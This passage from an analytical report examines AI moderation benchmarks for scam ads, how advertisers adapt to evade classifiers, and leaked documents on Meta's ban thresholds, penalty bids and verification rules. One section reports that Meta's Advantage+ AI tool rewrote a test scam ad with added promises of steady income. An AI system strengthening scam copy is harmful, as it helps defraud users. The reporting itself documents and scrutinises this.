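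These scores don't measure how often the models err in the field, because the researchers removed every item on which all their filtering models agreed. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 items, the models correctly agree on 9,000, and the best model gets 59% of the other 1,000 right. That model scores 59% on the benchmark but about 96% on everything the platform receives. The filter could also hide failures. It ran before the experts labelled anything, so it would have removed any disguised claim that every model mistook for harmless, which is the kind a seller would most like to find.

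The rules also contributed a lot to the low scores. When Xu and colleagues merged overlapping categories into a single set of instructions, GPT-4o's full accuracy on images rose from 27% to 58%, even though the instructions became much longer. In 79 of a sample of 100 errors, GPT-4o had detected the relevant content but failed to find the right rule or misinterpreted it. The disguise was a smaller problem, so a platform with similar trouble might gain more from rewriting its policies than from buying a better model.

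Xu and colleagues also tried separating description from judgment, much as Meta did. When GPT-4o described the images and GPT-4.1 judged the descriptions, partial accuracy rose from 59.6% to 61.7%. Some of that gain may reflect GPT-4.1's ability as a judge.

The models in this test, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old, so their scores don't describe current performance. *Beyond Risk Cues* (Wang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) provides a more recent comparison. Its dataset contains 6,614 YouTube videos, about a third of them scams, with 1,324 set aside for testing. Of the 888 harmless videos in the test set, 543 contained something that might look suspicious, such as a reward offer or a discussion of investment returns. The models received 12 frames from each video, along with its title, description and a transcript.

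| Model | Scams caught | Harmless videos wrongly flagged | Harmless look-alikes wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 89.2% | 12.6% | 20.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.3% | 9.8% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.9% | 8.6% | 14.0% |
| Small model, standard training | 87.4% | 4.6% | 7.6% |
| Small model, trained with debates | 85.3% | 2.7% | 4.4% |

The small model has 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In the debate version, one model argues first that the video is a scam and then that it isn't, software checks that the quotations on both sides are genuine, and another model decides. The small trained models caught about as many scams as the large general ones but wrongly flagged far fewer harmless videos. Their advantage may partly come from practice with the same labelling rules, because the training and test videos came from the same collections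 and were labelled the same way.

Some of the labels also depend on facts that the video doesn't show. One video labeled harmless offers viewers a chance to win a $50 Walmart gift card if they like, subscribe and comment. GPT-6.1-sol called it a scam, which counted as an error, but whether it was a scam depends on whether anyone ever received a gift card.

Even these models are less precise when violations are rare. In this test, 83% of Claude Opus 5.5's flags were correct. If only 1% of videos were scams and its error rates stayed the same, about 9% of its flags would be correct. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports results on randomly sampled posts from the social network Bluesky, rather than a hand-picked collection. The approach it describes scored 0.60 on F1, or 60 on the scale used for Meta's test, which was still nearly three times the score of Bluesky's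 own moderation system.

The choice of harmless examples matters too. *BLM-Guard* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a model for reviewing short video ads at the Chinese platform Kuaishou. The model identified both the general type of risk and the specific violation correctly 91.4% of the time, and its F1 on risky ads was 0.969. The violations in the collection came from ads that professional moderators had labelled or existing rules had flagged, and the harmless examples included popular ads with few complaints. Such a collection has many clear cases of both kinds but may have too few of the obscure, borderline ads that cause trouble in practice.

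In Yang and colleagues' results, their model recognized only 78.1% of harmless ads, a smaller share than five of the models they compared it with, although they describe it as the best on every measure. Another column gives 98.6% accuracy for ads with no risk, so the two measures must be calculated differently. If the lower figure reflects what advertisers would experience, the model would wrongly flag more than a fifth of harmless ads.

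### Fixed tests and advertisers who adapt

In all of these tests, every model judges the same items, which makes comparisons between models fair. In practice, advertisers choose what to submit, and they stop submitting what doesn't work. Suppose scammers use ten disguises equally often, and a model catches 99% of ads with nine of them but only 59% with the tenth. It catches 95% of the ads in a fixed test with that mix. Once scammers find out which disguise works best and all switch to it, the model catches only 59%.

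The better kind of model may depend on how familiar the scams are. Small models trained for the task did best on Wang and colleagues' test videos, which resembled the training data. But *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real scams of many kinds and found that general language models handled unfamiliar ones better than models trained specifically to detect scams. A platform might therefore use a small trained model for familiar scams and send a sample of the ads that model approves to a general model.

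Wang and colleagues also tested whether misleading arguments could make a model abandon a correct verdict. They wrote arguments for the wrong verdict using only genuine details from each video. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned fewer than 1% of their correct verdicts. The small model with standard training abandoned 12.9%, up from 8.5% before training, although a different small model became much harder to mislead after training. Debate training reduced the rates for the two small models to 2.2% and 4.4%. High accuracy on ordinary videos was therefore a poor guide to how well a model resisted misleading arguments.

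Some researchers now build evasion into their tests. *Yuvion LLM* (2026) describes a moderation model tested separately on familiar violations and on reworded or camouflaged ones, including forbidden advertising. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that fixed tests substantially understate how vulnerable moderation models are to people who adapt to the models' decisions. Their test covered only Chinese text and relied on AI models to imitate and score the evaders. It also didn't measure false positives, so a model that rejected everything would look perfectly robust.

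Policies also change. *ARGUS* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects ad review at the Chinese technology company Tencent, using new rules such as one against ads that exploit people's anxiety about their appearance. A model trained only on the old rules caught 44% of violations of the new ones. A similar model trained on examples of the new rules caught 75%, but it caught only 43% of violations of the old rules, compared with 86% for the first model, so an advertiser banned for an old trick could have tried it again.

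Tencent's ARGUS system uses AI models to generate opposing arguments about whether old ads break the new rules, then uses the results to correct outdated labels and train the ad-review model. It caught 84% of violations under both the old and the new rules.

Tencent then tried ARGUS on a small share of its live ads and kept its existing system for the rest. Experts re-checked both systems' decisions.

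| | Existing system | ARGUS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed violations | 1.42% | 0.92% |
| Wrongful flags | 0.35% | 0.32% |
| Ads handled without a person | 68.5% | 76.2% |

This is stronger evidence than a score on a fixed collection, because the ads were current and came from Tencent's actual mix of honest and dishonest advertisers. ARGUS reduced missed violations by about a third without flagging more honest ads. Despite the 0.92% figure, it may have caught far fewer than 99% of violations. If the figure is a share of all the ads reviewed, and 2% of those ads broke the rules, ARGUS missed nearly half of the violations.

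The live trial covered only a small share of ads, which also gave advertisers little reason or opportunity to adapt. Most of their ads still went to the old system, so tricks that worked against it were still useful. An advertiser whose ad ARGUS rejected might even have resubmitted it and had the old system approve it. To find out whether the improvement lasts, Tencent would have to repeat the expert checks some months after moving all its ads to ARGUS, when advertisers had learned what it rejects.

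## Leaked documents and test purchases: how Meta decides whom to ban

A trial like Tencent's shows how well a model judges ads, but a platform also needs rules for how sure to be before banning an advertiser and how much income to give up. Companies rarely publish these rules. Some of Meta's became public in November and December 2025, when Reuters ran a series of reports on internal documents that Meta's finance, legal, engineering, safety and other teams had written over the previous four years. Horwitz, who wrote or co-wrote every report, also bought ads to see what Meta would let through.

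### How much revenue came from forbidden ads

In late 2024, Meta staff projected that 10.1% of the year's revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams, illegal gambling and banned goods. They also estimated that users saw "higher risk" scam ads, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, 15 billion times a day. If three billion people use Meta's platforms on a given day, that averages five views per person.

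The higher-risk ads earned Meta about $7 billion a year. Divided by the number of views, that is about $1.28 per thousand views, although the two estimates come from different documents and may not match exactly. At that price, a scammer who takes $10,000 from one victim can pay for nearly eight million views.

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true share was lower because the estimate included many legitimate ads. This is plausible, since Stone said staff made the estimate to check Meta's planned spending on enforcement, and a rough count may be good enough for that. But he wouldn't give a corrected figure. According to Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, the company said only that fraud accounts for less than 10% of revenue, which would be true whether the share was 9% or 1%.

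Even if a third of the $16 billion came from legitimate ads, the rest would be nearly $11 billion. Meta's managers also used the 10.1% estimate as the baseline for their targets, which were to cut the share to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. They evidently trusted the estimate enough to plan around it, and they expected forbidden ads to supply more than 5% of revenue through 2027.

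Platformer points out that no platform publicly reports how common scams are, so it compares how many scam ads they removed. Google removed 415 million in 2024, while Meta had removed 134 million by November 2025. These counts are weak evidence for Platformer's inference that Meta does worse, because a platform that attracts more scammers will also remove more of their ads. Meta's staff concluded in internal documents that some of its main competitors were better at weeding out fraud. Their conclusion is more persuasive, because they had little reason to overstate how well competitors did.

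### From a fraud score to a ban

Meta bans an advertiser only if its systems put the chance of fraud at 95% or more. If 1,000 advertisers score between 90% and 95% and the scores are accurate, about 925 of them are fraudsters. Meta would let all 1,000 keep advertising to avoid wrongly banning the other 75.

After Meta blocks an ad, the advertiser can submit another, but a ban stops everything the advertiser runs. A mistaken ban can ruin an honest business, so it's reasonable for a platform to demand stronger evidence for a ban than for blocking an ad. An advertiser with a score of 70% can stay on Facebook and still have individual ads rejected. Meta also counts the two actions separately. Besides the 159 million scam ads mentioned earlier, it reported removing 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams, according to ABC News, although some of those accounts may never have bought an ad.

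People who retell the Reuters findings often confuse banning advertisers with blocking ads. OECD's *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025) describes the 95% rule as a threshold for blocking ads, which would make Meta's review look far weaker than the documents suggest. FOX 13 Seattle's *Meta scam ad lawsuit alleges company profited billions while misleading users* quotes a complaint in which the plaintiffs say that Meta doesn't remove ads even when the odds of fraud "are as high as 95%", and instead charges the advertiser more. But in Horwitz's account, 95% is the threshold for banning advertisers, and Meta could still block an ad from an advertiser it charges more.

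Meta also bans advertisers for repeated violations, under rules that depended on the customer. It blocked small advertisers only after flagging them at least eight times for promoting financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes and stayed open. If a classifier independently catches 99% of forbidden ads, as assumed earlier, an advertiser has about an 8% chance of getting at least one through in eight attempts and over a 99% chance in 500.

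A platform may have an innocent reason to allow large advertisers more strikes. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.3% of honest ads, about the rate in Tencent's trial, an honest company with 200,000 ads will collect 600 strikes. A platform can allow for this by counting strikes as a share of each advertiser's ads. Beijing Tengze Technology, one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers, did very badly even on that measure. In 2024 Meta found that more than half of the company's ads broke its rules against deceptive practices, and responded by charging it more for ads. Meta says it later cut ties with Beijing Tengze. Reuters looked for the company's listed headquarters and found that it did not exist.

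In 2025 a Meta employee began issuing a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams. More than six months after one report, Reuters checked five accounts named in it and found two still live, including one advertising unlicensed casinos. Meta took both down after Reuters asked about them. A better classifier would have made little difference in these cases, because Meta's staff had already identified the accounts.

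### Do penalty bids deter scammers?

Meta introduced penalty bids in 2024 for advertisers that it suspected of fraud but wasn't sure enough to ban. These advertisers have to pay more than an honest advertiser would to win an ad auction.

Whether the penalty works depends on how profitable the scams are. Suppose Meta is selling two ad spaces, each worth a thousand views. For each space, the highest honest bid is $10 and the next is $9, and the winner pays just enough to beat the next bidder. One scammer takes $12 from victims for every thousand views, and another takes $40. With a 50% penalty, a scammer has to pay $15 to beat an honest bid of $10.

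| | No penalty | 50% penalty | Both scammers banned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less profitable scammer | Pays $10 | Drops out | Banned |
| More profitable scammer | Pays $10 | Pays $15 | Banned |
| Honest advertisers pay | $0 | $9 | $18 |
| Meta's revenue | $20 | $24 | $18 |
| Views of scam ads | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Money taken from victims | $52 | $40 | $0 |

The penalty halves the number of scam views but reduces victims' losses by only 23%, because it deters one of the two scammers and the one who stays takes more per view. If scammers had to pay more than four times the honest bid, both would drop out, and the penalty would have the same effect as a ban.

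The effect is similar for the campaigns in the earlier break-even example. A campaign that takes in $100 an hour and spends $50 of it on ads keeps $50. If its ads become 50% more expensive, it keeps only $25 and has to survive twice as long to break even. A campaign that takes in $550 an hour from the same ads keeps $475 instead of $500, which is unlikely to deter the advertiser.

Honest advertisers pay the penalty too if Meta wrongly suspects them. A shop that earns $12 per thousand views would have to drop out along with the less profitable scammer. If honest businesses usually have thinner margins than fraudsters, the penalty will raise the share of fraudsters among the suspects who keep advertising.

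The auction can also favour convincing scams. The Consumer Federation of America sued Meta over scam ads in April 2026. According to PPC Land's account of the complaint, Meta considers the bid, the quality of the ad and an "action rate", which estimates how likely a particular user is to respond. If Meta multiplies the bid by the action rate, a 50% higher action rate can cancel out a 50% penalty on a scam ad. Horwitz reports that people who click on scam ads tend to see more of them, because Meta chooses ads to match each user's interests.

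Stone said that tests in the months after Meta introduced penalty bids showed a decline in scam reports and a slight decline in overall ad revenue. The fall in revenue is evidence that the penalties deterred many scammers. With the prices in the table, Meta's revenue falls only if more than five in six of the penalized scammers drop out. These prices are invented, though, and with a 10% penalty, revenue would fall once more than half dropped out.

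The revenue result also counts against the complaint's claim, quoted by FOX 13 Seattle, that "the riskier the advertiser, the more money Meta makes". This may be true of a single ad, but Meta's total revenue fell. Stone was comparing penalty bids with no penalty, whereas the plaintiffs argue that Meta should have removed these advertisers. Stone didn't say how much removing them would have reduced scams or revenue.

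Stone also didn't say how large either decline was. As with Meta's other figures on user reports, a drop in reports doesn't necessarily mean smaller losses. In the table, losses fell by much less than views did.

### A limit on lost revenue

In the first half of 2025, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. "Let's be cautious," the manager in charge wrote, adding that the limit covered revenue from both scam ads and harmless ads blocked by mistake. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit.

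The limit is much smaller than the estimated tenth of revenue that came from forbidden ads, but the figures aren't directly comparable because when Meta removes a scam ad, another advertiser takes its place. In the auction table, banning both scammers eliminates $20 of scam revenue but costs Meta only $2. At that ratio, the team could have removed $1.35 billion worth of scam ads before reaching the limit. Horwitz doesn't say whether Meta calculated the cost this way.

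According to the reports, Meta removed four fraudulent campaigns in 2025 that had been bringing in $67 million a month, which fits Stone's account. If it removed them in the first half of the year and counted all of that money as lost, two months without them would have nearly used up the limit. So Meta may have counted only the net loss, or it may have been willing to exceed the limit.

Even a flexible limit can affect whom a team bans. Banning one advertiser who spends $10 million uses up as much of the allowance as banning 10,000 who spend $1,000 each, so a team that wants to show many bans has a reason to leave the biggest spenders alone. Mistaken bans also use up the allowance, so a more precise classifier would let the team remove more fraud within the same limit.

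Meta's staff also compared scam revenue with the likely fines. In November 2024 they wrote that scam ads with "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or public figure, earned $3.5 billion every six months. They thought this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators, and elsewhere they anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion. *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025) describes this as treating fines as a cost of doing business. Stone denied that Meta's policy was to act only when regulators forced it to, but Meta does tell its investors that acting against illicit ads reduces its revenue.

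### Flagged ads that kept running

Meta sells most of its advertising in China through 11 large agencies, and it protected their accounts from its automated systems. When the software flags an ad from an ordinary account, Meta often takes it down at once. But a flagged ad from one of these agency accounts kept running until a person had reviewed it, which might never happen if the reviewers were busy. One of Meta's names for the arrangement was "mistake prevention", which suggests that it was meant to spare good customers from false positives.

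An ad could therefore keep running even after the classifier had correctly flagged it as a violation. If the classifier flags 90% of the forbidden ads from agency accounts and reviewers get to half of those flags within a day, its recall is 90%, but Meta has stopped only 45% of the forbidden ads by the end of that day. Under the strictest rule in the earlier break-even table, a campaign needed 63 hours to make its money back, so it would break even before a three-day review ended.

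Some agencies advertised this protection. Yinolink, one of Meta's official partners, promised an "80% lower chance of suspension than other regular agents" on its website, though it had reason to exaggerate. In May 2025, Meta's staff found that 800 Chinese ad accounts had generated $28 million in violating ads in the previous month, and that more than 75% of the spending came from protected accounts. That share alone doesn't show that protected accounts were worse than others, because most of Meta's Chinese advertising went through these agencies.

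When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies behind the accounts, another said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team instead proposed closing a group of accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month, a tenth of the total. Meta said these numbers weren't final and it eventually removed many dozens of accounts.

According to Lazarus, Meta removed or rejected more than 46 million ads from resellers over 18 months. Meta also detected more than 99% of the reseller accounts found to be breaking its fraud policies before anyone reported them. That figure excludes accounts that nobody has caught. Rob Leathern, who used to run Meta's business integrity operations, suggested a simpler approach of measuring how often each agency's ads break the rules and dropping the worst agencies. This would work even if Meta didn't know who an agency's clients were.

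### A test purchase for about $300

To see how easily a scammer could use these accounts, Horwitz approached the three resellers mentioned earlier, which asked for $30 or less per account. Horwitz used a real name with each and told them the ads would break Meta's rules. None objected, though they charged a slightly higher commission. Meta's partner directory listed one of them, Bluefocus, as a "trusted expert", and Bluefocus's website had a tutorial called "How to Advertise Illegal Products on Facebook".

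The ads showed cash and cryptocurrency raining down on a man at his computer and advertised earnings of 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. In an early test without agency protection, Horwitz confirmed that Meta's systems immediately shut down flagged ads. Ads placed through the rented accounts ran for a week in November 2025 and reached more than 20,000 users in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil.

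The difference suggests that the agency accounts helped, but it doesn't show how. Meta's software may have flagged the ads and left them running until a person could review them, or it may never have flagged them. Either way, the ad looks approved to the advertiser. Measuring how much protection the accounts gave would require a larger experiment that randomly assigned the same ads to protected and ordinary accounts.

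The test was also small. Even if Horwitz ran ads through all three accounts and Meta stopped none of them, the true chance of getting through could be as low as 37%, because at that rate all three would succeed about 5% of the time. But the test does show that someone could openly ask to run forbidden ads, pay a small fee and get them in front of thousands of people, since one success is enough to show that.

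Meta also offered to make the ads more persuasive. Its Advantage+ tool, which uses AI to generate new versions of an ad, suggested 10, some with AI-generated people of different ethnicities. One began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and offered "a steady weekly income with our proven system". Horwitz's original, which lawyers had approved, was only a question. The new version added a promise of steady income and a claim that the system worked. Meta proposed running all 10 and spending more on those that performed best. A scammer who accepted would get several more attempts at passing review and free research into which version attracts the most victims.

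Horwitz declined, partly because Reuters doesn't allow its reporters to make false claims. So the test doesn't show whether Meta's review would have approved the wording Meta's other software had written. Rhode Island has since sued Meta, alleging among other things that its AI advertising tools sometimes helped scammers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). In California, a federal judge dismissed two proposed class actions that blamed the tools for nearly $30 million in investors' losses (Law360, *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*). The judge relied on a recent ruling that federal securities law bars such claims, so the dismissal doesn't settle whether the tools helped scammers.

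### Scams that broke no rule

In the autumn of 2024, police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Meta's staff found that only 23%, or about 34, broke its written policies. They wrote that the other 77% "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". These included offers of 80% off a designer brand, promotions for fake concert tickets, and job ads from people falsely claiming to represent major technology companies.

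This is a gap in the rules, not the classifier. A classifier that applied the policy perfectly would flag about 34 of the examples and pass the other 112. Meta would measure its recall as 100%, but by the Singapore police's count it would miss three-quarters of the scams. More training wouldn't help, because reviewers who follow the policy would label those 112 as permitted, and the model would learn to pass them.

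In April 2025, Meta staff found $250,000 worth of cryptocurrency scam ads from an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister. "Current policies would not flag this account!" they wrote. Stone said that Meta removed the ads for other reasons. A rule against impersonating a head of government should be fairly easy to write. A rule for the designer discounts would be harder, because honest shops have clearance sales and a reviewer can't tell from an ad whether the goods will arrive.

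The 23% also doesn't measure the share of all scams that Meta's rules cover. The police probably found these examples after review had already removed many of the scams that broke the rules. Suppose the rules cover 60 out of 100 scams and Meta catches 80% of those. Twelve of them get through, along with the 40 that the rules don't cover, so only 23% of the 52 remaining scams break the rules.

### What the leaked documents can prove

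A single authentic document can prove that a rule existed, or that someone at Meta believed something at the time, but not how consistently staff applied the rule or whether other documents contradict it. Reuters' sources chose which documents to share, and Reuters chose which parts to publish, so Stone's complaint that the documents give "a selective view" could be true even if every quotation is accurate. Reuters did report some material that reflects well on Meta, including its targets for reducing scams and managers' praise for staff who had succeeded.

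Meta's replies make some of the findings more certain. Stone disputed what the 10.1% and 0.15% figures meant but accepted that both were real, and he explained the purpose of penalty bids. Horwitz reports no denial of the 95% threshold or the strike counts. The evidence about motives is weaker because a strategy memo may express only one team's view. The rules date from 2024 and 2025, and Meta may have changed them since.

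The lawsuits that followed have mostly repeated the leaked documents, which doesn't make the documents any more reliable. The U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *V.I. Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Meta to Protect Children* announced the first case by an attorney general over scams on Meta's platforms. That case cited the Reuters reports. California's Santa Clara County sued in May 2026, and Quartz (2026) describes the leaked documents as the "backbone" of the county's argument. Rhode Island's complaint, filed on October 22, 2026, also draws on them.

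Rhode Island added some evidence of its own. According to Stanciuc, the state's examples include an ad promising to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days, which appeared in Meta's Ad Library in more than 2,000 versions. This helps confirm that such ads ran in large numbers, but it doesn't show how Meta decides whom to ban. The European Commission doesn't mention the ban threshold, penalty bids or revenue limit in its December 2026 press release.

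Meta hasn't published a corrected revenue estimate in response to these cases, and its legal arguments don't depend on one. In September 2026 it asked a court to dismiss a suit over scam ads on the grounds that its terms of service don't promise the "impossible task" of keeping users from ever seeing misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). But Santa Clara County's case relies partly on Meta's public assurances that it fights scams, which the county treats as part of the misconduct, according to The Star's *California county sues Meta over scam ads* (2026). If any of these cases reaches the exchange of evidence, the plaintiffs could demand the full documents, and Meta could produce the ones it thinks Reuters left out.

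Even a complete set of documents would describe only Meta. Without similar documents from Google or TikTok, outsiders cannot tell whether a 95% threshold for bans is unusually lenient or normal for the industry.

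## What happened when enforcement or the law changed

If someone measured scam ads before and after a rule changed, the comparison can show how much fraud the new rule prevented, which a leaked copy of the old rule doesn't. Social scientists call this a natural experiment because researchers study the change but didn't make it. Several things usually change at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the rule. With advertising, most of the measurements also come from the company or government that made the change.

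### Meta's crackdown on Chinese advertisers

China blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets its companies advertise on them to people abroad. Those companies brought Meta $18.4 billion in 2024. According to the documents that Horwitz and Tham reported on, Meta calculated that about 19% of this came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Meta set up a special team, and in the second half of 2024 the share fell to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

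The rebound makes this stronger evidence than a fall alone would be. Scam ads might have declined by coincidence just as the team stepped up enforcement, but it would take a second coincidence for them to recover just after it stopped. The figure is a share of revenue, though, so it can rise without any increase in banned ads if honest advertisers spend less. The retailers Shein and Temu, which Meta's staff didn't consider a source of the fraud, together spent about $17 million a day in mid-2024, or roughly a third of Meta's Chinese revenue. If both had stopped advertising and nothing else had changed, the share would have risen from 9% to about 14%, which wouldn't fully explain the rise to 16%.

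New agencies are another possible cause of the rebound. In 2023 Meta stopped accepting new Chinese ad agencies because they were doing so much harm, and in 2024 it lifted the freeze to "unlock" revenue. By late 2024, when Meta reimposed the freeze, the new agencies were bringing in ads worth $240 million a year. Half of those ads, worth $120 million, broke Meta's rules, but a rise of seven percentage points is worth about $1.3 billion a year. Most of the rebound therefore probably came from existing agencies. The freeze alone hadn't kept banned ads down either, since their share was 19% while it was in force.

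It's also unlikely that Meta searched harder for violations in 2025, because disbanding a team that looks for them should reduce the number found. The figures can't show which of the team's methods worked. Meta shelved other measures that had done well in internal tests, but the documents don't describe them.

Staff wrote in late 2024 that the team had been "asked to pause" after an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", meaning Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg didn't order its closure but told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. Both accounts could be partly true, since a manager can end a temporary team early. But in February 2025 managers gave up the goal of making Chinese ads as clean as those from other countries, and aimed only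 to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone said this was part of focusing on the most serious harms worldwide.

The documents also describe a worldwide decline in scams on Meta's platforms during China's Golden Week holiday in October, when hundreds of millions of people there travel. Because the holiday takes people away from work but doesn't change Meta's rules, the decline supports Meta's estimate that about a quarter of all its ads for scams and banned products come from China. It also suggests that much of the scamming still depends on people being at work.

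### Compulsory verification in Taiwan and Singapore

In 2023 Taiwan passed a law requiring platforms to verify anyone who advertised financial products. Regulators weren't satisfied with Meta's response, so they extended the requirement to all advertisers. The new law took effect on July 31, 2024 (Ministry of Digital Affairs, *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Regulation of Internet Advertising Platforms*, 2024). Meta's staff wrote that regulators had threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. They calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan, which would make it cheaper to leave. Reuters reported that Meta complied instead. Singapore has also made verification compulsory.

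Before the change, Meta estimated that about 18% of its advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke its rules on false advertising or banned products. In its tests, verification immediately cut scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore by as much as 29%. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that investment scam ads had fallen by 96% and impersonation ads by 94%, and it has since published weekly counts that show even larger falls. KOCPC (2026), a Taiwanese technology site, reports police figures for fraud as a whole.

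| What fell | By how much | Dates compared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scam ads in Meta's tests | Up to 29% | Just before and after verification |
| Investment scam ads the ministry detected | 99%, from 77,484 a week to 388 | Peak week of 2024 and average for June 2026 |
| Impersonation ads the ministry detected | 98%, from 38,139 a week to 670 | Peak week of 2024 and average for June 2026 |
| Fraud cases reported to police | 43% | August 2024 and July 2026 |
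| Money lost in those cases | 71% | August 2024 and July 2026 |

Meta's tests measured the immediate effect of verification on scam ads, while the ministry counted two kinds of ad over a longer period in which Taiwan was doing much more than checking identities. If verification removed 29% of investment scam ads at once, the other measures would have had to remove about 94% of the rest to produce a total fall of 96%.

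Those other measures included a portal where people could report scam ads and an AI system that Taiwan built to scan ads on Meta's platforms. Platforms also have to remove a scam ad within 24 hours of an official notice, with fines of up to NT$25 million (about $780,000), according to the Taipei Times (2024). The ministry credited the AI scanning when it told the Taipei Times (2025) that fake celebrity ads had dropped from over 30,000 a week in May 2024, two months before the law took effect, to under 1,000.

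Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation* (2026), which cites the 96% as evidence for verification, warns in a footnote that the ministry hadn't given a definition or a baseline. The weekly counts now supply a baseline, but it is the worst week of 2024. Comparing a peak with an average exaggerates any fall, though probably not by enough to matter much here. Even if an ordinary week in 2024 had only a tenth as many ads as the peak, investment scam ads would have fallen by 95% and impersonation ads by 82%.

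More seriously, the ministry counts only the ads its scanner detects, so scammers who learn to avoid the patterns it looks for will disappear from the count. Scammers don't seem to have given up on Taiwan. *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source* (2026) reports that Meta removed 10.9 million scam ads there between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, and KOCPC puts the number for 2026 alone at over 3.1 million. Meta therefore removed about 82,000 a week before 2026 and 110,000 a week since. If Taiwanese users see far fewer scam ads, the reason is probably in large part better removal rather than scammers staying away.

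The police figures don't depend on the scanner, so they are better evidence that people are safer. Losses fell more than cases did, and the average loss per case roughly halved. But these figures cover all telephone and online fraud, compare only two months, and could reflect anything else that banks or police did in between. *Meta removed 780 million fraudulent ads in Taiwan* (Yang, 2025) reported warnings that scammers were moving to private messages in which they pose as the victim's acquaintances. Police totals would include losses from those messages, which a count of ads would miss.

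### Where the blocked ads went

Many advertisers ask Meta to show an ad in several countries. When Taiwan's rules stopped an unverified advertiser from reaching people there, Meta's software showed the ad more often in the other countries on the advertiser's list. Staff wrote in March 2025 that revenue was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and added, "This would go for harm as well." Meta therefore recovered much of the revenue it would have lost.

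Suppose a scammer spends $1,000 on ads in five countries, $200 in each, and one country starts requiring verification. If Meta spreads the money evenly over the other four, each now gets $250 worth of scam ads. Spending on scam ads falls by 100% in the country with the new law but remains $1,000 worldwide.

The increase elsewhere can be too small to notice. Taiwan's $342 million is about 2% of the $16 billion that Meta expected to earn worldwide from forbidden ads in 2024. If verification removed 29% of Taiwan's share and Meta showed all of those ads elsewhere, forbidden ads in the rest of the world would rise by only about 0.6%. Displacement is probably incomplete, because few people in Brazil would fall for an ad in Chinese that features a Taiwanese celebrity.

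Displacement also makes these laws harder to evaluate. A researcher might compare Taiwan with a country that didn't change its rules, to account for worldwide trends. But if some of the ads blocked in Taiwan moved to that country, the gap between the two would exaggerate how much fraud the law prevented.

A local rule can still be worthwhile for the people it protects, and it gives other governments a reason to adopt the same rule. In briefing notes for Zuckerberg, Meta's staff warned that regulators in countries that received the displaced ads were likely to crack down as well. They also wrote that unless verification was "enforced globally", Meta would be moving scams around instead of stopping them.

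### What verification costs and what it can't stop

Meta's staff estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion and could reduce total revenue by up to 4.8%, because unverified advertisers could no longer buy ads. Based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, the lost revenue would be up to $7.9 billion. A Meta executive told The Media Leader that "real scams" might have brought in 3% to 4% of the company's 2024 revenue. If both figures are right, the staff must have expected to lose some revenue from honest advertisers or other banned ads too.

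The staff thought Meta could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks, so time wasn't the obstacle. They planned to announce a voluntary worldwide programme in the first half of 2025, but Meta's leaders postponed the announcement and then cancelled it, for reasons not given in the documents.

The cost of verifying an advertiser depends on what the platform checks. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser. Ofcom puts the cost of confirming an email address or phone number at four or five pence, so a platform that gains 400,000 advertising accounts a year would pay at most £20,000 for these checks, plus set-up and maintenance. Such a check doesn't establish anyone's legal name, but confirming an email address at a bank's own domain is good evidence that the advertiser works for the bank.

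Stone told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet" and "works best in concert with other, higher-impact tools". Meta's data partly support this. In Taiwan, unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones, so verified advertisers still produced a third of it. Singapore's home affairs ministry said in late 2025 that it still had "deep concern" about scams on Meta's platforms and would expand its verification rules.

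Scammers can get around these checks with the forged documents and rented accounts described earlier. If the account is rented, the platform may have verified the agency without knowing anything about its client. In Horwitz's test, though, Meta's system wouldn't let the rented accounts advertise in Taiwan or Singapore, where the law requires verification.

A check that scammers can beat may still be useful if beating it costs them money. In the earlier example with a ban after three rejections, raising the price of an account from $30 to $100 would lengthen the break-even time from 24 hours to about 71. Ofcom's proposals would help keep that price high. They would require platforms to compare new advertisers with banned ones and to set out when they will recheck an account. Ofcom suggests rechecking an account when it changes its name or becomes active after a long gap, both possible signs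 of hijacking.

### Cleaning the searches that regulators used

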